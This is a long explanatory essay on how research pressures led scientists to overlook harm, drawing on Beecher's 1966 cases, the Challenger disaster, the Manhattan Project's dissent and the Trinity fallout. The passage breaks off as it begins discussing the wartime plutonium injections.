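# How research culture leads scientists to disregard harm to people

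## The four pressures and the explanations they compete with

Research culture means the conditions, rewards and shared habits of scientific work. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have used it to explain recurring cases in which researchers with good reputations and no wish to hurt anybody injure the people they study or put the public at risk. On this view, four pressures in the way the work is organised help cause the harm: isolation, career incentives, optimism about results, and the pressure to finish a project that is nearly done. Under these pressures, a scientist may miss a danger in her own project that she would spot at once in somebody else's, or see it and carry on.

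None of the four pressures is enough to produce harm by itself, since a great many scientists work to deadlines, want promotion and believe in their own hypotheses without ever hurting anyone. But the pressures do make harm more likely. The same researcher on the same project is more likely to notice the danger, or to stop, if an outsider is free to object or the deadline is removed. These causes don't excuse anyone, because a researcher who stopped looking for danger when the work absorbed her still had a duty to look.

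### Where the idea comes from

In medicine the idea goes back to Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard Medical School. In June 1966 he published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which briefly described 22 experiments whose investigators had risked "the health or the life of their subjects" without warning them or asking their permission. The historian David Rothman (1991) describes several of these experiments in *Strangers at the Bedside*. Researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections to study other ways of preventing complications, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. Others fed live hepatitis virus to residents of a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, and still others injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly hospital patients without saying what the cells were.

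Beecher named no investigators, but he said the work came from leading medical schools, university hospitals, the armed forces, industry and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Oliva, Chekan and Barr (2022) point out in *Beecher's Bombshell and the Complicated History of Informed Consent* that editors of prestigious journals had also accepted the studies. A few rotten individuals are a poor explanation for a pattern this widespread. The editors of the journal that published Beecher's article suggested another explanation in a comment reprinted in *Time* magazine's *The Ethics of Human Experiments* (1966): "the desire for results seems too often to have outweighed the means" of getting them.

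Beecher's own record fits the claim. In 1956 he and two colleagues published a study of LSD in student volunteers, one of whom turned pale, had no palpable pulse and made slight convulsive movements. Beecher did not mention informed consent. In a public lecture in 1965 he conceded that past work in his laboratory was open to ethical criticism (quoted in Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, 2001, *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*). When he presented his examples to a meeting of journalists that year, two physicians, one of them from Harvard, called a press conference to accuse him of gross exaggeration. Six of the seven reviewers for the *New England Journal* later opposed publication, but the editor overruled them.

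In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a mechanism she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had found damaged rings after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that a safe margin remained and accepted the risk. Shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers started each new analysis from what they had accepted in the last one.

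On the evening before the Challenger launch, with unusual cold forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers reversed the advice. Earlier accounts had blamed managers for gambling with safety to keep to the schedule. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that years of small decisions had already changed what everyone involved counted as safe. The launch was an engineering decision, not an experiment on patients, so applying her idea to a laboratory, or to an AI company as some writers now do, is reasoning by analogy.

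The philosopher of science Heather Douglas emphasises the attraction of the problem itself in *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”*, an essay for the 2017 MIT Press edition of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. A technically sweet problem is one whose solution is so attractive that people pursue it before asking what it is for. Victor Frankenstein discovers how to give life to dead matter, tells no colleague, stops writing to his family and hurries towards a full test. He sees that he should not have made the creature only when it wakes. Douglas argues that people with a little more distance from such work can often see what those doing it miss. A novel cannot test that argument, and her historical parallel, the building of the first atomic bombs, is a single case.

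The phrase "technically sweet" comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He used it in 1954, at the hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, to describe a design for the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee he chaired had advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The objection, he testified in the transcript that Polenberg edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". By 1951 Edward Teller and others had found a much better design. Oppenheimer said that if the committee had known of it in 1949, its report could hardly have had the same tone, because when you see something technically sweet "you go ahead and do it" and argue about its use afterwards. Readers often take the phrase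 as a remark about the atomic bomb, and this reading has some basis, since he added that it had been the same with that bomb.

Oppenheimer's testimony suggests that a better design would have weakened the same people's moral objection, but the reason may have been more innocent than a disregard for harm. He also told the hearing that the committee had to weigh what the enemy was likely to do and how inevitable the weapon was. A design that works for one country will probably work for its rival, which is a respectable reason to change one's mind.

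### How each pressure is supposed to work

Isolation is the separation of a project from people who could object, whether by secrecy, distance or a closed circle of colleagues. Scientists usually learn that a plan is objectionable the same way they learn that a calculation is wrong: somebody else tells them. Without outsiders, the remaining colleagues share the same training and goal, hear no objections from one another and take the silence for agreement. Nobody asks whether the subjects would still take part if they understood the procedure, and it goes ahead. Beecher's examples suggest that a closed circle can have this effect without any secrecy. The investigators had published their methods for any physician to read, but the public dismay and letters from legislators that Rothman describes came only after newspaper reports.

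Career incentives are rewards in money, rank, priority or reputation that depend on the project going ahead. The researcher loses them if the work stops, while the subjects bear the physical risk. Doubts therefore threaten her interests, and she begins to demand more proof of bad news than of good. She puts off an extra test or describes the risk in softer words, and a patient agrees to something he would otherwise have refused. She need not be greedy, since the head of a laboratory may be thinking of her staff's salaries. Beecher wrote of his own profession in 1966 that a young physician knew no major medical school would give him a permanent post unless he had proved himself as an investigator.

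The need for funding can also make scientists more optimistic. *The culture of scientific research*, an account of a project by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain, attributes "overpromising" by researchers partly to funding and public expectations. A scientist who has promised a result to get a grant has a reason to keep believing in it.

Optimism about results is a belief in a project's success strong enough to make researchers discount evidence of harm. A researcher who expects a treatment to work reads an early bad sign as a fluke or a fault in the patient, and gives the next patient the same dose. Optimism can also keep subjects from being warned as they should be. White (2020), in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, describes how Albert Calmette, a developer of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, persuaded a court that the vaccine was already routine treatment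 rather than an experiment, which meant nobody had to tell parents about its risks. In the German city of Lübeck, 251 newborns received the vaccine in 1929 and 1930, and 72 of them died of tuberculosis. Investigators traced the deaths to a virulent strain that had contaminated the local supply, so Calmette's confidence explains why parents were not warned much better than it explains the deaths.

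The pressure to finish comes from deadlines, past effort and an almost complete result, which make it harder to stop or slow down. Near the end of a project, little work seems to remain, and stopping seems like an enormous loss. The team considers only how to finish, no longer whether it should, and puts off objections until after the harm has happened. Technical sweetness belongs mainly under this pressure. According to White, so does one decision in the Tuskegee syphilis study, when officials judged their data too important to abandon even after penicillin had become an effective treatment.

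In practice the pressures occur together, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. A secret project usually has a deadline, and a famous scientist usually has both a reputation to protect and a high opinion of his methods. The explanations can also be circular. If the only evidence of a researcher's optimism is that he ignored the warnings, then calling him optimistic just restates that he ignored them. The explanation needs separate evidence, such as a letter or a contract from before the harm.

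### Three kinds of disregard

Disregard for harm takes three forms, and the pressures explain some better than others. Sometimes researchers do not look for harm. In another of Beecher's examples, surgeons removed the thymus from 11 children during heart operations to see how skin grafts would take, when nobody knew how losing the gland would affect a child later in life. Sometimes researchers find signs of harm and explain them away, as the engineers did with the O-rings.

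Researchers sometimes know they are harming people and continue anyway. Beecher described a study in the Philippines in which doctors withheld chloramphenicol, the best drug for typhoid, from 157 of 408 charity patients. Of the patients denied the drug, 36 died (23 per cent), compared with 20 of the 251 who received it (8 per cent). If the doctors already knew what the drug could do, as Beecher held, a failure to notice harm can't explain their conduct. The theory can cover such a case only if the pressures change what people are willing to do, which is a larger claim and harder to prove.

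Disregarding harm is different from fabricating data. A scientist can disregard harm and still report every result truthfully. Beecher could compile his list from published papers because so many investigators had done that. Fabrication deceives the people who read the results, and the scientist responsible may never work with a patient. *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (2026) lists fabrication and lack of informed consent as separate forms of misconduct. The two problems overlap when someone hides bad results so that a treatment can continue. Apart from such cases, we can infer little about how many researchers disregard harm from the number who fabricate data.

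### The rules on consent and review

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after learning its purpose and risks. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg set out the ten principles now known as the Nuremberg Code in their verdict on 23 people tried for experiments on prisoners in Nazi camps. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* (Mead Jasperse and Kelly, 2023) lists the principles. They require voluntary consent, allow the subject to leave, and oblige the scientist in charge to be ready to stop if injury, disability or death becomes likely. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, followed in 1964 with the Declaration of Helsinki, which allowed for research on children and others who cannot consent. Neither document was law in the United States. After the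 press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, the federal government issued comprehensive regulations in May 1974 and Congress passed the National Research Act that July. These measures led to the present system of ethics review boards, committees that must approve research on people before it starts. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* (Salhia and Olaiya, 2020) explains that the boards can also monitor research, demand changes or refuse approval. The Act also created a commission, which wrote the Belmont Report (finished in 1978, published in 1979). The report's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoid harm and increase benefit) and justice in who carries the burdens of research.

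### Five rival explanations

The simplest competing explanation is that some people are callous or dishonest and would do harm in any laboratory. If this explains the harm, offenders should be few and should offend again when they change jobs, while colleagues under the same conditions should behave well. Beecher thought that most of his cases came from carelessness and thoughtlessness, and the number of institutions involved supports this. Yet Harkness and colleagues note that he distrusted formal rules and review committees, and believed that a conscientious and compassionate investigator protected subjects best. Bad character and research pressures can also combine, if a competitive field promotes the people who worry least about harm.

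Contempt for the victims helps explain who gets hurt, which the four pressures do not. Beecher's subjects included institutionalised children, senile patients and the poor. A deadline may explain why a researcher hurries, but not why he does so at the expense of those people. Still, researchers can put people at risk without contempt for them. Benjamin Waterhouse, a Harvard professor of medicine, vaccinated seven of his own children against smallpox around 1800 and then exposed three of them to see whether the vaccine had worked. Confidence was enough to make him take that risk, though his children, unlike most of Beecher's subjects, stood to benefit. Researchers may also pick vulnerable people merely because they are at hand and cannot easily refuse. At Willowbrook State School in New York, the site of the hepatitis experiments, the lead researcher could point to the parents' signatures.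 Mead Jasperse and Kelly report reasons to think that parents expected a signature to move their child up the school's waiting list.

War and state power are a pressure when a government orders, funds or hides dangerous work, or persuades scientists that the danger to a few people is small compared with the danger to the nation. Rothman argues that the influence of war on research outlasted the war itself. In his account, most researchers before the Second World War worked on a small scale, experimented on themselves, their families and their neighbours, and usually hoped to cure them, while the investigators on Beecher's list had inherited different habits from wartime research. If this explanation is right, behaviour should change when the emergency ends, or at least when the habits it left behind die out.

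Beecher's critics argued that he had judged the 1950s by later standards, and that the rules were missing because nobody had yet settled what a researcher owed a subject. Rothman asks why, if research ethics was so undeveloped, outsiders shuddered when they read about the experiments. The record of rule-making also counts against the critics. Germany had official guidelines on human experiments in 1931, before the camps. In 1953 the National Institutes of Health began to require consent from healthy volunteers, and Oliva and colleagues write that researchers ignored the policy. Researchers also spoke against compulsory consent in the US Senate in 1962 and at Helsinki in 1964. Beecher himself had objected in 1961 when the US Army put the Nuremberg Code into its research contracts. So the rules were missing partly because researchers did not want them, and a theory of research culture needs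 to explain that absence. Harm done after 1974, with review boards in place, is a fairer test of the critics' explanation.

Lastly, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the strongest answer to Beecher's penicillin example. Charles Rammelkamp began studying the servicemen in early 1949, when, according to *Time*, no one knew whether penicillin was the best treatment. He continued through 1953 to refute another investigator's claim that it was not, and published in 1954. Beecher could not have written "it is known" before then. If *Time* had the dates right, this defence holds for the rheumatic fever. It doesn't excuse the lack of consent, because the men did not know that they were in an experiment, and Rammelkamp could have told them without any medical discovery. Judging whether harm was foreseeable in other cases also requires evidence of what the researcher had read and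 who had warned him when he went ahead.

### Why the cases give no rate

Most such cases became public because they ended badly. A death leads to an inquiry, a lawsuit or press coverage, which produces the documents historians use. A project that ran under the same pressures and hurt nobody leaves no such record. If nine in ten laboratories work to a deadline, about nine in ten disasters will involve one even if deadlines do no harm, and a reader who studies only the disasters can mistake deadlines for the cause. The same bias can also hide a real cause, because a well-isolated project may injure people without outsiders hearing of it.

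In an early attempt to count unethical studies, Beecher reviewed 100 consecutive studies published in an excellent journal in 1964, and 12 seemed unethical to him. The count rests on one man's judgement of one journal, and it doesn't show what pressures the investigators were under or how many subjects were harmed. Collecting more examples of disasters would not show how much pressure contributes to harm. Someone would have to count the injuries in projects under strong pressure and compare them with those in similar projects that were not.

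## Los Alamos, 1943–1945: finishing the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, led by General Leslie Groves with British and Canadian help. Its bomb-design laboratory opened in 1943 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with Oppenheimer as director. Many of the scientists, some of them refugees from the Nazis, joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. That reason disappeared between late 1944 and Germany's surrender in May 1945, yet almost none of them left, and the laboratory worked faster than before. Its bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year.

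People build weapons to kill, so nobody who understood the work could overlook the harm the way one of Beecher's surgeons could. The scientists who feared a German bomb had accepted that harm in order to stop Hitler. Once that danger had passed, they had reason to ask again whether the harm was justified.

### How the German threat disappeared

The fear of a German bomb faded over more than a year. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was getting nowhere, but Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while doubts remained. In June 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. Better evidence came that November, when Allied troops were followed into Strasbourg by Alsos, a mission to find out what German physicists had done. The scientists it captured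 there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, found a large trove of papers, according to HistoryNet. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves still waited for full confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had begun to doubt the project's purpose earlier. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. The evidence for this remark is Rotblat's memory. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos showed him a file that accused him of planning to parachute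 into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented much of it. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

The reason Rotblat heard most often from colleagues who had shared his motive but stayed was scientific curiosity, the attraction of what Oppenheimer later called "technically sweet". These colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some wanted to postpone the debate until Japan had surrendered, because they believed the bomb would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.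 Rotblat added that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how their work would be used.

This is one man's memory of private conversations, published forty years later, and he gave no numbers. But a letter from before the bombing supports what he said about curiosity. In early July 1945 Edward Teller, then a physicist at Los Alamos, explained to Leo Szilard why he would not protest against the bomb's use. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, wrote, "I worked because the problems interested me", and added that he could not claim to have acted simply from duty. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, calls this strikingly honest. Teller also made a moral argument that using the bomb in combat might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. So curiosity explains why he did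 the work, but he may have had other reasons for wanting the bomb used.

### Wilson's meeting and the German surrender

Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, called a meeting in early 1945 on the impact of "the gadget", the Los Alamos name for the bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he dated it between January and April and thought perhaps 20 people came. In a documentary film, transcribed as the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, he said 30 to 50. Oppenheimer had warned him he would get into trouble with army intelligence. Wilson held the meeting anyway, and Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion.

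The group asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would soon meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations. If they did not know by then that an atomic bomb was possible, he argued, they would plan the peace without considering it, and the army might keep the weapon secret afterwards. Those present agreed to go back to work and demonstrate a bomb before the meeting.

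Wilson later called this a rationalization, but it was a serious argument, and the people who accepted it had at least stopped to think. However, it came with a deadline, which the laboratory missed. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April, and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, nearly three weeks before the first atomic bomb test. If the argument had been the main reason for hurrying, missing the date should have reopened the discussion, but Wilson described no second meeting.

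Germany surrendered on 8 May. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and a physicist on the project, told the film-makers that most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist, but that after the surrender "nobody slowed up one little bit". He did not think the war with Japan was the reason. He said that "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and that they were anxious to see the thing work. Robert Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender. But the Saturday Evening Post's *The Birth of the Bomb* (2015) reports that some people who knew the secret asked on the day of the surrender why the work should continue, though only a few admitted to qualms about using the bomb.

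Looking back, Wilson could not understand why he had not walked away. He said in the film that it "simply was not in the air", and that he knew of nobody who had suggested leaving or who had left at the time. Rotblat had left four months before Germany's surrender, for the same reason that Wilson thought should have made him leave too. The intelligence chief had made sure that Wilson would not hear of it from Rotblat. Wilson had thought of the argument against the project himself, but isolation kept him from knowing that a colleague had acted on it.

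### The Chicago scientists object

Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had to prove that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and work out how to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb. By 1945 they had done most of this. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who was in charge at Chicago, briefed his staff on the committee's findings the next day. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that he was convinced scientists should take a large part in the decision, and traces the protests that followed to this briefing.

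Seven scientists led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck wrote *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which argued mainly from the future security of the United States. Other countries knew the basic science, so the American monopoly would last a few years at most, and America's crowded cities would then be easy targets. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. Few would believe a country that proposed to abolish such an indiscriminate weapon after secretly building it and suddenly using it. The scientists therefore recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. America might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

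The Franck Report also addressed the pressure to finish. It anticipated the argument that taxpayers had spent so much on the bomb that the public would demand a return. It replied that Americans already accepted large stocks of poison gas that the army did not use, and that the factories could serve peaceful purposes. It answered the objection that scientists had started the project and should not shrink from its result by explaining that they had hurried because of Germany.

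Four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, including Oppenheimer and Compton, disagreed. In mid-June they wrote that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

Compton then asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives the number of scientists as about 250 and dates the poll to before the first bomb test. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes and dated the poll to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday and came after the test. Thursday 12 July would fit both the weekday and a poll held before the test.

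| What the United States should do | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to make Japan surrender quickly at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
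| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer was ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a blast over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, added the first two rows together and reported that the scientists broadly supported the plans for using the bomb. It is equally correct to add the second and third rows, which gives 72 per cent who wanted Japan to see a demonstration and have another chance to surrender. On any reading, only 19 of the 150 voters ruled out military use in that war, so most of the Chicago scientists objected to the lack of warning rather than to military use itself.

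Szilard wanted scientists to object on moral grounds. He had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, and he became the project's most persistent critic. His first petition to President Truman, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard never submitted it because he rewrote it to win broader support (Szilard, 1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*). The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked that America not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Of the 70 signers, including Szilard, at least 12 worked in biology or health, judging by their job titles.

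At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project had another research laboratory as well as uranium factories, at least 67 people signed a version of the petition asking for a demonstration before the bomb was used. Howard Gest, who had been a chemist there, found their signatures decades later in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 152 signers across three versions. Szilard gave the papers to Compton, who passed them to Nichols, who passed them to Groves. They reached Stimson's office only on 1 August. Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file, and Truman never saw them.

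Szilard also sent copies of the first version of his petition to Los Alamos. In the accompanying letter, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded his colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest the Nazis' immoral acts. Teller received the petition and consulted Oppenheimer, and nobody circulated it.

### Why the two laboratories differed

The timing supports the explanation that Los Alamos scientists were too busy to reconsider their work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that the Chicago scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts once the main work had moved elsewhere, and the historian Rotter writes that Szilard's talents had become less relevant to making the bomb. Los Alamos scientists, by contrast, had become busier. Plutonium from the project's reactors turned out to undergo spontaneous fission at a high rate,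 which ruled out the simplest design. Wilson's *A Reluctant Division Leader* describes how Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in August 1944 to develop an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Wilson remembered working nearly every night until he dropped, then coming in on Saturdays and Sundays. He said it was very hard "to stop and think". Szilard posted his petition on 4 July 1945, and it arrived during what Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* calls the "hectic two weeks" before the first test.

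The laboratory's behaviour after the war also fits this explanation. On 30 August 1945, two weeks after Japan stopped fighting, its scientists founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which soon campaigned for international control of atomic energy. The staff were largely the same as during the war, and so was the director. But the deadline was not the only thing that had changed, because the war was over and the government had revealed the bomb's existence.

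Workload has two weaknesses as an explanation. First, Szilard was arguing for a demonstration in the summer of 1942, when the project was only getting under way, so his dissent did not come from having spare time. Second, busy people at Los Alamos found an evening for Wilson's meeting, and left it resolved to work harder, partly because their director had persuaded them.

The two leaders treated dissent differently. Compton told his staff about the government's plans, asked for the poll and passed on the petition. Oppenheimer tried to stop Wilson's meeting and talked Teller out of circulating the petition. Some accounts say that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found no sign of a formal ban. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Teller recalls that Oppenheimer told him scientists had no business meddling in politics,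 and says that he was ashamed to have listened. Teller's letter to Szilard counts against this memory, because it presents much the same opinion as Teller's own. But Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying that he believed they agreed, so he may have left out any pressure from Oppenheimer because Oppenheimer would read the letter.

Compton gave the Chicago scientists information and a way to reply. This explains why they put their doubts in writing, but not why so many of them had doubts. Compton's own opinion does not explain the difference from Los Alamos, since he had signed the same advice as Oppenheimer.

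Secrecy explains the contrast least well. Groves imposed it at every site, and his practice of telling people only what they needed for their jobs reduced the number who could have signed anywhere. Scientists at Los Alamos knew more about the bomb than almost anybody in Chicago. They were also exposed to Chicago's ideas, because Wilson travelled there about once a month as a courier and discussed the idea of a demonstration at both sites. At Oak Ridge, dozens of people signed under the same rules before the military stopped the petition as a security risk. Fear of punishment was not limited to Los Alamos. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* documents that Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard on the day Szilard posted his letters. Few of the petition's signers could work on weapons after the war.

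On balance, workload best explains why so few scientists at Los Alamos spoke up in the summer of 1945, and leadership explains much of what happened when somebody did. The evidence cannot separate the two completely, because Oppenheimer drove the work. Scientists had also sorted themselves to some degree. Those who most wanted to build the bomb had a reason to go to Los Alamos, where they could still hope to see it work, whereas Chicago's main experiment had already succeeded in December 1942.

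### The argument for carrying on

After Germany's defeat, Americans were still dying in the Pacific, and their government was preparing to invade Japan. In an interview at the National Security Archive, Rotblat himself said that many colleagues changed their minds about the bomb when they heard how cruelly Japan treated prisoners, and came to feel it might be needed to end the war quickly. Stimson wrote in 1947 that only a tremendous shock would make the emperor and his generals surrender, and that it would save many times more lives, Japanese as well as American, than it took. Historians still dispute this, but a scientist who believed it in 1945 had a moral reason to hurry and would have seen leaving Los Alamos as disregard for harm.

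The scientists did not decide to bomb Hiroshima. The Interim Committee had reached its conclusion ten days before Franck's group finished its report, and Truman took final responsibility. Lilli Hornig, a Los Alamos chemist who thought the petition a good idea, believed the military had decided long before. Teller told Szilard that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" gave scientists no special right to say how the country should use it.

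This defence is strong enough that continuing to work after May 1945 does not by itself prove that anybody disregarded harm. But it is less convincing as an explanation of what the scientists were thinking. Frank Oppenheimer denied that he and his colleagues kept going because of Japan, and CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few questioned the work, since they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. Deferring to politicians is also a weaker defence when the politicians rely on scientific advice. Robert Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Yet according to Wellerstein, scientists on the project had worked hard to make the bomb deadlier and had made no technical effort to find a bloodless way of using it before the advisers gave this answer.

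### The people near the Trinity test

The war with Japan is a weaker excuse for the risk to people in New Mexico. Los Alamos tested its plutonium bomb, in a test code-named Trinity, at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945. The bomb stood on a 100-foot tower in the desert about 200 miles south of the laboratory. The government had moved ranchers off the test site, but other ranching families lived within about 20 miles of the tower.

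The organisers knew about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and the wind carries away. In June, two of the laboratory's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that it could land on nearby towns and force people to leave. Hirschfelder later recalled that few colleagues believed them but nobody dared to ignore the possibility. James Nolan, one of the laboratory's doctors, took a safety plan to Groves, who worried that precautions would attract attention. By Nolan's account, Groves asked him whether he was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers. Groves eventually accepted precautions, but nobody warned the residents. He stationed about 150 soldiers with vehicles near the site and sent out men with radiation meters. According to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting film, he also secretly agreed with the governor on a plan to evacuate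 the state in a catastrophe.

The test was scheduled for political reasons. Truman was to open talks with Churchill and Stalin at Potsdam, outside Berlin, on 17 July, and wanted to know by then whether he had a working bomb. Oppenheimer told his 1954 hearing that the laboratory had been under "incredible pressure" to test it before the meeting. Jack Hubbard, the project's chief meteorologist, had preferred later days in July and correctly predicted thunderstorms on the 16th. Rain could have washed a great deal of fallout onto a small area. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test for an hour and a half until the weather improved, but they kept the date. Wilson remembered feeling that there would be a test on 16 July "come hell or high water". According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Truman returned to the negotiations with a new advantage after news of the success reached Potsdam.

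After the explosion the monitors followed the cloud north-east and found the heaviest fallout about 20 miles away, in an area they had thought was uninhabited. The next day they discovered a family living there in a house hidden from the road. They judged that the dose was below the doctors' limit for evacuation, so they evacuated nobody and did not tell the family what had happened. The army announced that an ammunition store had blown up. On 21 July Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported to Groves that the dust had been a potentially serious danger across a strip about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised against holding another such test within 150 miles of where people lived.

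The deadline explains why Groves and Oppenheimer accepted unsettled weather. Secrecy better explains why nobody warned the families, because evacuating them beforehand would have revealed to the whole district that something large was coming. The deadline explains less here, since the army could have kept the same silence if the test had been held later. Secrecy less clearly explains why officials still said nothing after 6 August, when Truman announced the atomic bomb. Residents went on drinking rainwater from their cisterns and milk from their cows, and no official advised them to stop.

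In 2020 the US National Cancer Institute published estimates of the cancers that Trinity's fallout would cause up to 2034 among the roughly 580,000 people who lived in New Mexico at the time of the test. Its researchers reconstructed the doses from the few measurements made in 1945 and from interviews about what people ate and drank at the time. They estimated that the fallout would cause between 210 and 460 solid cancers other than thyroid cancer, between 80 and 530 thyroid cancers, and at most about 10 leukaemias. These are 90 per cent uncertainty ranges, and their upper ends add up to about 1,000 cases. The same population would have had about 183,000 solid cancers without the test, so nobody can identify the victims by counting cases or tell a particular patient that Trinity caused the disease. The researchers attributed a much larger share of thyroid cancers, between 4 and 20 per cent,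 to the fallout.

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who fell ill after living downwind of the later tests in Nevada. It left out those who lived downwind of Trinity, and their descendants and neighbours campaigned for years to change this. The law had lapsed by the time Congress revived and extended it in a budget act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. A person who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000, and surviving relatives can claim for the dead. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply and do not have to prove that fallout caused the cancer.

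## Research done in secret: the plutonium injections and the gene-edited babies

The secrecy that kept families near the Trinity test uninformed also hid a medical experiment. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project, and then for the civilian agency that replaced it, injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients who could not benefit from it. Seventy years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, edited the genes of human embryos for use in pregnancies and told only people he had picked. He Jiankui chose to work in isolation, which the state had imposed on the plutonium doctors. Isolation may have made these researchers more willing to accept harm, or they may have already accepted it and used isolation to hide it.

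### What the plutonium was for

The fullest account of the injections is the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE, which President Clinton set up after the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified five of the patients in 1993. The committee accepted that the doctors wanted to protect workers from plutonium. Plutonium gives off alpha radiation, which cannot pass through skin but damages tissue from inside the body. Much of the plutonium that enters the body settles in bone, as does radium, which had already caused fatal cancers.

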